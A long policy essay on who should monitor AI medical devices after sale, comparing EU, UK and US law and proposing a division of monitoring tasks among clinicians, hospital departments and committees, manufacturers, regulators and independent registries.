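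TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, so it has an interest in the outcome. Still, there is good reason to treat manufacturers and hospitals differently. A manufacturer that already runs one surveillance system gains little from documenting a second. Article 26 of the Act, which covers hospitals that use AI, duplicates almost nothing because device law requires little of a hospital that has bought a device.

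### British law and the National Commission

Ministers made the 2024 regulations on 16 December 2024, according to the UK Parliament's record, and they took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply in England, Wales and Scotland, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. If a manufacturer supplied a copy of a device before June 2025, that copy stays under the older, less detailed surveillance rules.

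Hospitals in England also have duties under DCB0160, an NHS clinical-safety standard. It applies when an organisation introduces health software that could affect patients, whether or not the software is a medical device. The hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, who has to be a registered clinician, and keep a log of hazards. It must also produce a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers the supplier.

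For the collapsed-lung tool, one hazard would be that an emergency doctor takes a missing flag as an all-clear. The log would record the hazard's causes, likelihood and severity, and what the hospital does to prevent it, such as labelling unprocessed X-rays. The safety officer reviews the entry when the software or its use changes. The log is valuable, but a hospital could keep an excellent one without ever calculating the tool's sensitivity. It might record "performance declines over time" as a hazard and "staff will report concerns" as the control, although staff who review single outputs can rarely see a decline.

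The MHRA set up the National Commission in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. The Commission is a non-statutory body, so it cannot make rules (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*). Seventy-three percent of the people and organisations that chose to answer its call for evidence disagreed that the current framework is sufficient (HTN, *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026).

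The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Mondaq sorts them into 23 on regulation across a product's life, 11 on sharing responsibility across the health system and 10 on trust and transparency. Several would change what happens after a hospital switches a tool on:

| Subject | Position now | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Information about performance | Manufacturers must collect it, but hospitals need not supply it under device law | Clear and, where appropriate, standardised ways to report and share it |
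| Division of work | Whatever the contract says | Contracts that allocate responsibilities, including risk controls |
| Staff training | No AI-specific duty in device law | Healthcare providers should equip staff to use AI |
| Planned updates | No provision for change control plans in device law | Introduce them |
| Market entry | Assessment before sale | Staged authorisation, with limited use while evidence accumulates |

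The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). This commits it to act, but the middle column will remain accurate until Parliament or ministers change the law. Burges Salmon lists ten priorities for the next year, including stronger checks after sale, conditions for safe deployment and a culture of reporting. The recommendation on contracts is the easiest for hospitals to adopt early, because they can put the terms into their next purchase without waiting for legislation.

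The third phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing regulatory ideas on real products, will focus on post-market surveillance, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). A health bill would let ministers create a licensing system for devices. Britain now relies on private approved bodies, but the MHRA might then license devices itself, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The bill leaves the details to later regulations, so it is not yet clear what a licence would require after a device is sold.

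### American duties and the FDA's powers

American manufacturers must investigate complaints, correct the causes of recurring problems and report certain incidents and recalls. These duties largely overlap with the British cycle but involve less routine reporting. Most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The FDA does not generally require a periodic safety report for these devices, but it usually requires an annual one for the few that go through full premarket approval.

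The FDA can demand more. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows it to order a surveillance study of a moderate- or high-risk device that meets at least one of four conditions:

- Its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.
- Manufacturers expect significant use in children.
- It stays in the body for more than a year.
- It sustains or supports life outside a hospital or similar facility.

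Only the first is likely to fit the collapsed-lung tool. The FDA could argue that a missed flag can delay emergency treatment. The manufacturer could answer that a radiologist still reads every X-ray, so the tool's failure alone is unlikely to harm anyone. Output review would then weaken the legal case for ordering system-level monitoring, even though reviewers may catch fewer errors than either side assumes.

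Such orders are also slow. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and up to 15 months from the order to start the study. If the tool's sensitivity had already fallen to 80%, the hypothetical hospital would have more than 60 extra misses in those 15 months. The study would normally last no more than three years, so it could end before a later decline began. This power is much better suited to answering a specific question about a known risk than to tracking software continuously.

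The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on 18 August about medical devices that use generative AI. The agency asked for comments on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards, and raised the possibility of relying more on monitoring after sale. The paper is a consultation, so it does not change manufacturers' duties. It concerns future devices, since none of the AI devices on the FDA's list in September used generative AI.

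The case for relying more on monitoring is that nobody can test every question a doctor might ask. A tool that answers 1,000 test questions without a dangerous error could still have a true dangerous error rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean 150 dangerous errors a year at a hospital that asked it 50,000 questions a year. A larger test would narrow the uncertainty but could still leave out unusual cases in which the tool fails.

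The argument against a lighter review before sale is that monitoring finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them, and American hospitals have no general duty under device law to look for them. In April 2026, the FDA cited the limits of post-market monitoring as one reason for refusing to exempt radiology software from review. A lighter review would be easier to defend if the FDA made it conditional on data from named hospitals and limited use until the results came in. Without such a condition, the manufacturer would benefit from earlier sales while patients would be exposed to more uncertainty.

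### Tools outside device law

Surveillance duties apply only to manufacturers of medical devices, so in Britain they do not cover an AI scribe intended only to write notes. In England, the DCB0160 standard partly fills this gap by requiring the hospital to log hazards such as an allergy missing from a note.

The AI Act can apply to a tool that medical device law does not cover. The Act separately lists certain uses as high-risk, including triaging emergency patients, and the rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027. An ordinary AI scribe would probably not count as high-risk, but software that ranked patients in an emergency department might, even if its supplier had persuaded regulators that it was not a device.

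Hospitals also build tools for their own patients, as the Mayo Clinic did with its 17 radiology algorithms. Article 5 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation exempts such devices from most of the usual requirements if the hospital meets certain conditions. The hospital must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level, and it may not transfer the device to another legal entity. It must also review its experience of using the device and correct any problems, which is a simple form of post-market surveillance. The European Parliament's health committee favours more flexibility for these devices, according to Calea Europeană.

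An exempt tool may also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. Under the main test, a device is high-risk only if an outside body must assess it, and a hospital that uses the exemption does not need that assessment. British device law does not generally cover a device that a hospital makes and uses only within its own organisation, although DCB0160 does. American law exempts licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice, but it is not clear whether this exemption covers a large hospital group's software.

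Tools that a hospital builds itself can be as safe as those it buys. Their developers can look up what happened to the patients and fix a fault the same week, which few outside suppliers could do. The danger is that the developers judge their own work. The hospital may also have nobody able to maintain a model if the one data scientist who understands it leaves, and there is no supplier to call.

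The largest gap in the law concerns general-purpose models. A company that sells a chatbot for writing and research and makes no medical claims does not become a device manufacturer merely because doctors ask the chatbot about their patients. Suppose each of a hospital's 200 doctors asks such a chatbot five clinical questions a week. Over 50 working weeks that is 50,000 questions, as many as the hospital's chest X-rays. Nobody is required to check whether the chatbot's answers were right, whereas the manufacturer of the collapsed-lung tool must monitor its performance.

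Once the high-risk rules apply, a hospital that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become its provider under Article 25 of the AI Act and take on a provider's duties. This is much more likely for a hospital that tells its emergency doctors to put every case of chest pain through a chatbot than for one whose doctors occasionally look something up. But the informal use is harder to monitor, because doctors may use their own accounts and leave no record at the hospital.

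Supervision of these systems is also divided between the European Union's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, except for medical devices and a few other categories. National authorities supervise the devices and, in most cases, the organisations that use chatbots. The AI Office can therefore investigate whether a chatbot's supplier obeys the AI Act, but device regulators also review harm to patients, and the AI Office has no comparable task.

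### Rules made for implants

Device surveillance developed around products that are physically the same wherever doctors use them. If a batch of hip implants contains a weak metal part, the part is weak in every hospital. Surgeons' skill and patients' health also affect the results, but the manufacturer can usually learn a lot by pooling results across hospitals. The collapsed-lung tool, by contrast, may work well at one hospital and badly at another because of a new X-ray machine, even though the software is identical. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) notes that Britain's National Commission recognised that performance can vary between settings, over time and after updates.

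Pooling results from many hospitals can hide a fall in performance at one of them. Suppose 40 hospitals use the tool, each with 500 collapsed lungs a year, and the manufacturer knows the result of every case. At 90% sensitivity, it expects 2,000 misses, and chance alone would usually keep the total between about 1,920 and 2,080. If sensitivity falls to 80% at one hospital, the expected total rises to 2,050, which is still within that range, even though misses at that hospital have doubled from 50 to 100, far more than chance would usually produce there. The British regulations require the manufacturer to choose a statistical method for finding trends, but they don't require it to apply that method to each site.

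The rules' concern with implants also shows in where they direct regulators' attention. Approved bodies have to write a review of each periodic report on implants, other class III devices and certain laboratory tests. For class IIa or IIb software, they only have to take the report into account in their wider checks. This was a sensible use of reviewers' time when the main danger was a device that surgeons could not easily remove, but it is less sensible for a diagnostic tool that reads millions of X-rays.

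In other respects the rules suit software fairly well. The British definition of an incident, like the EU's, includes a decline in performance. It also covers cases where a diagnostic device produces an erroneous result that informs a treatment decision. The manufacturer must collect enough information to describe the device's performance accurately and compare it with similar products. Applied strictly, this existing requirement would call for much better data than most hospitals now collect.

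Manufacturers of laboratory tests must tell the British regulator when wrong results become significantly more common than the instructions state. This is close to a duty to report drift, because it compares actual performance with a published figure and does not depend on harm to a particular patient. The rule does not cover software that reads scans, and extending it to such software would help a great deal. Emory's audit of its lung-clot tool found a sensitivity of 80%. Under an extended rule, a manufacturer that had stated 93% would have to treat such a finding as possible grounds for a report to the regulator. The manufacturer would still need a hospital to do the audit and send it the result.

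## Who should own each task

Current law requires manufacturers to monitor their tools, but they cannot see most of the results. Hospitals can see those results but usually have no duty to check them. Somebody has to own that checking, meaning that they answer for it even if others do part of it. Three quarters of American hospitals reported that multiple entities were accountable for evaluating their predictive models, according to ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health IT. Several groups can usefully contribute to an evaluation, but if all of them are accountable, each may assume that another is doing it.

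A good owner needs access to the relevant data, the skill to interpret them, the authority to act and freedom from conflicts of interest. If new X-ray machines lower the collapsed-lung tool's sensitivity, for example, the owner has to see every radiologist's reports, tell a real decline from chance variation, be able to restrict the tool, and have nothing to lose by admitting that it has got worse. No candidate meets all four requirements for every task.

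### The clinician

The clinician is the obvious person to review the tool's output for a single patient, because she has the image, the notes and the patient in front of her and can reject the output. But she sees too few cases to monitor the tool as a whole, and she usually has no training in how to evaluate software.

In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on doctors to review an AI tool's output shifts responsibility for safety from the developers to the doctors. They describe a case in which an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to justify skipping the biopsy, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

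She is more likely to be blamed for wrongly overriding the tool than for wrongly following it. Suppose the tool flags nodules she considers harmless and is right about one in 50 of them. If she always overrides it, one patient in 50 gets a late cancer diagnosis, and she is held responsible. If she always follows it, the other 49 have unnecessary biopsies, and probably nobody blames her. She therefore has a conflict of interest, even though she has no connection with the manufacturer.

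The main argument for keeping the doctor in charge of each decision is that she has information the tool lacks. The public also wants her involved. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Research Engagement Report* (2026) describes a survey of 2,214 British adults in which removing human oversight made every proposed use of AI less acceptable. But people can want a doctor to make the decision without expecting her to guarantee the software. Toro-Tobon and colleagues' criticism applies to expecting that guarantee, and the evidence on how many errors reviewers miss supports them.

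According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and support. For the collapsed-lung tool, the radiologist's role could be to read every X-ray as if the tool did not exist and report anything odd. She would have no duty to judge whether the tool's sensitivity had changed. For the thyroid tool, the hospital could send serious disagreements to a second doctor, so that the endocrinologist does not have to choose alone between a biopsy and a possible lawsuit.

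In the longer term, Price wants regulators to test whether tools work safely with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once the tools are on sale. This could help places with few specialists, where a tool that needs a specialist to check it is of little use. But these places are also the least able to notice when a tool stops working. Price cites an algorithm for detecting pneumonia that did well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings. His long-term plan therefore depends on outside experts checking each site, or at least each type of site.

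### Legal exposure when following or overriding a tool

Doctors' fear of liability affects who will accept which task. In England and Wales, the best guide so far is a legal statement on accidental harm from AI, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce coordinated. The law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies it to clinical negligence. A court would still ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the clinician did, and whether that opinion withstands logical analysis. On that test, neither following a tool nor overriding it is automatically safe:

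| | Clinician follows the tool | Clinician overrides the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Little exposure | Negligent if no responsible body of opinion would support the override |
| Tool is wrong | Negligent if she failed to understand the tool or apply her own judgement; otherwise a claim against her should fail | Little exposure |

A radiologist could also be negligent for not using an effective tool. In every case, the patient has to prove that the negligence caused the harm, which may be hard if nobody can reproduce the output the tool would have given.

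The law leaves a gap in liability for wrong AI outputs. If the clinician reasonably relied on the output, the patient may have to claim against the developer instead. But the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective products, and software that is not part of a physical product may not count as one. The Act might therefore cover an X-ray machine with built-in AI but not a chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to consult on this.

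Most claims will be against the hospital. An NHS trust cannot delegate its duty of care, so Clyde & Co thinks the trust is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. NHS Resolution's *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* also considers claims far more likely against the NHS body than against the developer. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against English hospitals, and its cover applies even when staff use AI outside approved processes, provided they are treating NHS patients as part of their job. An English hospital doctor is therefore unlikely to pay damages herself, but a claim could still harm her career, and NHS Resolution does not cover the cost of defending criminal charges of gross negligence.

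NHS Resolution advises hospitals to document reasons for following or overriding a tool's recommendations. Requiring a reason only when staff override the tool would make following it easier, which would encourage automation bias. For important decisions, the software should prompt staff for a short reason either way.

In the MHRA's call for evidence, 75% of patients and members of the public considered the existing liability framework insufficient, as did about half of healthcare professionals and healthcare providers. Most industry respondents (62%) thought that existing laws work in most cases but leave gaps, and another 14% thought them sufficient. The respondents, who had volunteered, also disagreed about who should be liable. Some chose the professional, some the provider and others the manufacturer.

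Companies at a roundtable organised with the trade association techUK worried that clinicians could become "liability sinks", blamed for systems they did not design. The companies still preferred clearer guidance to new legislation, according to the National Commission. At another roundtable, with law firms, NHS bodies and doctors' defence organisations, participants said that calling a product "decision support" can help push liability onto clinicians. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, argues that they should not automatically be liable for tools others supply (eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*).

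One healthcare professional sensibly suggested to the MHRA that liability should depend on control, reasonable reliance and the quality of the safeguards. A radiologist should answer for signing reports without opening the images, the hospital for connecting new X-ray machines without testing the tool on them, and the manufacturer for releasing a faulty version.

### The department and the hospital's AI committee

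The radiology department is well placed to own routine monitoring of the collapsed-lung tool. It has the tool's flags and the radiologists' reports, it knows when an engineer will upgrade a machine, and its lead radiologist can change the reading list the same day. But the person who monitors the tool may also have persuaded the hospital to buy it. The radiologists' reports are also the reference standard, so an honest audit may expose their own mistakes.

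A hospital-wide committee can bring together skills that one department lacks, including statistics, IT, patient safety and law. It can also suspend a tool that several departments use. But it sees problems later than the department does, and it has its own conflict of interest if the hospital has left a radiologist's post empty because of the tool.

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends both a named clinical owner and a multidisciplinary oversight body. The supplier can provide documents and updates, but the hospital remains responsible for authorising the tool and keeps its own record of the version in use.

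Banks have dealt with a similar conflict over the models they use to make loans and estimate losses. American bank regulators advised in 2011 guidance that the people who validate a model should generally not be those who develop or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. They wanted validators to have the right incentives, enough technical competence and enough influence to get changes made. Banks were to apply the same principles to models they bought.

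Hospitals can copy the principle more easily than the staffing. A bank learns from its own accounts which borrowers failed to pay, but a hospital needs experts to establish which patients had a collapsed lung. Few hospitals could also afford a separate validation team. For less money, the committee could name a checker for each tool who neither chose it nor runs the department that uses it. The department would do most of the audit, but the checker would pick the random sample, review the disagreements that the department had dismissed and report directly to the committee.

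### How many hospitals check their tools

The best figures on capacity come from surveys of American hospitals about predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of getting worse. Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' responses to a 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota. About 65% of the hospitals used such models. Of these, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, so nearly 900 hospitals were using models they had not checked for bias.

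The figures for 2024 are better, but they depend on how many of its models a hospital has to check before it counts. The "all or most" figures below come from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, and the others from Healthcare Dive's report on ASTP's analysis:

| What the hospital checked | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Any models, 2024 |
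|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 82% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% | 74% |
| Performance after introduction | – | 58.1% | 79% |

Even these figures probably overstate how much hospitals evaluate their AI, because they rely on hospitals' own answers and a single quick test could count as an evaluation. They also concern predictive models, so they provide little information about checks on image-reading tools or scribes. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, according to the title of a more recent study, so these questions don't cover a growing share of hospitals' AI.

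Small and remote hospitals use less AI. In 2024, half of critical access hospitals (small hospitals at least 35 miles from another) used predictive models, compared with 80% of other hospitals. The machine-learning study found that large hospitals were 15 percentage points more likely than small ones to adopt such models, after adjustment for other differences. Hospitals in a health system were 27 points more likely to adopt them than independent hospitals.

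Healthcare Dive reports that Nong and colleagues found hospitals were more likely to check accuracy and bias locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or built their own models. Small independent hospitals often have none of these advantages, so they probably check less. If belonging to a health system is what helps, they may get some of the same benefit by sharing staff and data with other hospitals.

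### The manufacturer

The manufacturer knows the software best and is the only party that can fix it for everyone. But it has a clear conflict of interest, because bad results may reduce its sales, and it usually cannot see what happened to the patients.

The American Hospital Association wants manufacturers to do more of the monitoring. In 2025, the FDA asked how to track AI devices in use and received more than 100 comments, which MedTech Dive summarises. The Association argued that hospitals struggle to find flaws in "black box" systems, and that rural and critical access hospitals may lack the staff for continuous monitoring. It asked for requirements ranging from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on a device's risk. The American College of Surgeons also wanted suppliers, not surgeons, to be responsible.

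This argument is strongest for faults in the software, since it would be wasteful for 500 hospitals to look for the same fault separately. It is weaker for faults that come from a hospital's own machines or staff, because a manufacturer cannot tell remotely that, for example, emergency doctors have started to treat a missing flag as an all-clear. The Association also has a financial interest, because its members would have to pay for any monitoring that manufacturers did not do.

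Industry groups told the FDA that existing controls suffice. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the Medical Device Manufacturers Association's list of these controls, which include gathering feedback, handling complaints and correcting faulty products. The trade association AdvaMed warned that extra rules could duplicate manufacturers' existing quality systems and that no single approach suits every device. The groups have a point about uniform rules, because a tool that measures heart size for a routine report does not need the same surveillance as one that looks for strokes.

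Complaints are a poor source of data on misses because users often don't notice them. Regulators also can't assume that every quality system works well. RAPS reports that complaint handling and feedback are among the areas FDA inspectors criticize most often under the new quality rules, though those rules cover all kinds of devices.

The Scottish breast-screening tool's recall rate tripled after an upgrade to the mammography machines. This is strong evidence against another suggestion from the manufacturers' association, that locked tools, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale.

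Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests, confusion and distress. Patients asked for these effects to be measured, which neither side had offered to do. The hospital is best placed to measure them because its records show the extra visits and its staff can ask patients about the rest. It should share the results with the manufacturer.

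### The regulator

A regulator has the most authority and no product to sell, but it has too few people to monitor every tool in every hospital. If each of the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list were used at 20 hospitals, there would be more than 32,000 installations to monitor. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, note that the FDA has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand its surveillance significantly. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has said that the agency cannot by itself oversee AI tools after they are sold.

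The regulator should set and enforce the minimum requirements. It could require manufacturers to publish results by site, for example, and investigate those that don't. It should also change its reporting forms. The American Hospital Association points out that the FDA's current categories (malfunction, injury and death) leave no place for risks specific to AI.

### Independent bodies and shared registries

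An independent body can compare tools it has neither sold nor bought. ECRI, which already collects reports of AI errors, now has an FDA contract to help develop a method for evaluating AI devices in everyday clinical use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026, according to Health Data Management. ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help build the method, which should measure how devices perform over time.

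The contract is for developing a method, so hospitals cannot yet hand any monitoring over to ECRI. Schabacker did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of participating hospitals. The hospitals that volunteer will probably be ones that already monitor their tools fairly well, and a method that suits them may be too demanding for others. ECRI should include some small hospitals and pay them for their time if necessary.

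Registries go further by collecting results continuously. In the United States, the American College of Radiology already runs one, Assess-AI, which compares AI outputs with radiologists' reports and shows each site how its results compare with those of other sites. Such a registry can suggest whether a decline in performance is local or widespread. But because it depends on the reports, it will miss errors that the tool and the radiologist share.

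Coleman and Pencina propose a similar registry for other high-risk devices. Software at each hospital would turn patients' records into anonymous totals, and the registry would compare the totals and warn the hospitals, the manufacturer and the FDA about problems. Hospitals would not have to share individual records or hire AI specialists. Manufacturers would join partly to avoid lawsuits. Under an American rule, a manufacturer can sometimes avoid liability if a doctor who knew the risks chose to use its device, but Coleman and Pencina argue that the rule would not protect the makers of complex AI, because doctors cannot fully assess the AI's risks.

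Their plan has two weaknesses. It concentrates on devices that can give different outputs for the same input, which would leave out the collapsed-lung tool, although that tool can fail on images from a new machine. For some devices, they suggest rerunning the manufacturer's original test cases, which would not reveal such a failure, though they would also allow tests on hospitals' own data.

The other weakness is that Coleman and Pencina suggest having the registry run by a supplier of electronic patient records, which would already have the data. But Epic supplies both the records and the sepsis model, so it would be judging its own product. An organisation with nothing to sell in that field would be a better choice, even if it took longer to connect to the records.

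Independent bodies can also receive reports that hospitals would rather not publish. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend confidential reporting of AI safety events to independent organisations. Confidentiality should encourage honest reports, but hospitals choosing a tool also need to know about the tool's faults. The organisation receiving the reports could publish the tool's name and the type of fault without naming the hospital.

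### Fixing responsibility by contract

Britain's national commission favours sharing responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators, with contracts that set out each side's commitments, HTN reports. For the collapsed-lung tool, the hospital might promise to report confirmed misses to the manufacturer every month and to warn it before changing X-ray machines. The manufacturer might promise a month's notice of updates, access to the old version for comparison, an answer about any dangerous fault within two days, and no penalty if the hospital switches the tool off.

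This is a practical way to connect the manufacturer's expertise with the hospital's data without waiting for a new law. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, supports the general idea and says that managing AI's risks is not the job of any one organisation. But shared responsibility can give every party an excuse not to act. A contract clause such as "the parties will jointly monitor performance" assigns the task to nobody, so each task should have one named owner.

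Contracts can also assign risk to the wrong party. A large supplier's standard terms may make a small hospital responsible for every error. NHS Resolution warns that hospitals that agree to carry the manufacturer's risk could face additional liability. It advises them to require adequate indemnity cover from the manufacturer and a clear way to recover money after a claim. National model clauses would help, because a small hospital cannot negotiate on equal terms.

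But money and staff matter more than wording. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation and a member of the commission, said the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI safely (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*). For example, if a contract makes the hospital responsible for a quarterly audit, the hospital has to pay someone to do it.

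### A proposed division of the work

The table assigns each task to the candidate with the best combination of data, skill, authority and independence. The last column lists the main disagreements.

| Task | Owner | Data needed | Power to act | Who would assign it differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review one output | Clinician | The image, the notes and the patient | Accept or reject it for this patient | Price would eventually remove this step for tools that prove safe without it |
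| Check daily that the tool is working | Department | Eligible cases, cases processed and flags | Restrict the tool, call the supplier | The American Hospital Association would give more of this to manufacturers |
| Audit accuracy, bias and the quality of review | Department, with a checker from outside it | Reports, second readings, outcomes and patient groups | Restrict the tool, or ask the committee to suspend it | The Association and the surgeons prefer the manufacturer; Price prefers outside experts |
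| Test the tool before use and after changes | Hospital committee | Archived cases, version numbers and planned changes | Refuse or delay the change | The Association would require manufacturers to retest periodically |
| Collect incidents and patients' experiences | Hospital safety team | Staff reports, complaints, extra visits and logs | Alert the committee, manufacturer and regulator | Little disagreement, though many want simpler reporting |
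| Suspend or restore the tool | Hospital committee, or the senior clinician on duty in an emergency | Audits, incidents and the risks of the fallback | Switch it off or on | Little disagreement |
| Find and repair faults in the software | Manufacturer | Results from every hospital, by site | Repair, warn or recall | Industry groups agree, but oppose new monitoring rules |
| Compare performance between hospitals | Independent registry | Anonymous totals in a standard form | Publish results and warn users | Coleman and Pencina would let a records supplier run it |
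| Set minimum duties and enforce them | Regulator | Manufacturers' reports and the registry's findings | Demand data, order corrections or withdraw the tool | Industry groups want to keep existing duties; the British commission wants stronger powers |

If clinicians' review is an unreliable safeguard, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue, a hospital cannot leave the other tasks in the table unassigned and count on the clinician to catch whatever goes wrong.

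### The same division in a small hospital

A hospital a tenth the size of the hypothetical one would take 5,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 50 would show a collapsed lung. It might have two radiologists, one IT specialist and no statistician.

The IT specialist can easily compare the number of X-rays taken each day, about 14, with the number the tool processed. Counting flags works less well as a daily check, because almost half of all days would have no flags even if the tool were working normally. A week without a flag would happen by chance only about once in five years, so it would be a good reason to call the supplier.

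The audit would take a little over eight hours a year, because the tool and the radiologists would disagree about 250 times and each disagreement would take two minutes to review. The bigger problem is that the hospital has too few cases to reliably detect a doubled miss rate. It would expect five misses in a normal year and ten if the rate doubled, but about one normal year in eight would have eight or more misses, and about one year in five at the doubled rate would have seven or fewer. Price's random audits would be even less informative at this scale, because reading a tenth of the unflagged X-rays would find about one miss every two years.

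A hospital with two radiologists would also struggle to audit the tool independently, since one of them probably chose it and the other shares an office with her. The hospital could exchange audits with a similar hospital nearby, with each reviewing the other's disagreements. A larger hospital or a registry could combine the results and do the statistics. The small hospital would keep the tasks that need someone on site: reviewing outputs, checking that the tool is running and switching it off.

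If manufacturers did most of the monitoring, as the American Hospital Association wants, the small hospital would have less of this work to do. It would still have to send the manufacturer the radiologists' reports or the results, because the manufacturer could not identify the tool's misses from its flags alone. The manufacturer could build an automatic export into the tool, and the hospital could make that a condition of buying it.

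*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* says hospitals of any size must have explicit ownership, documented evidence, a tested plan for responding to outputs, and authority to stop using the tool. A small hospital can meet these conditions even if it can't detect every decline quickly, and imperfect monitoring isn't necessarily a reason to reject a tool. With the earlier assumptions about harm, going without the collapsed-lung tool would seriously harm about nine more of its patients in ten years, while an undetected fall in sensitivity to 80% over the same period would harm about one. But the hospital should wait to use a tool that calculates drug doses until someone can check it properly, because that tool has a much safer fallback.
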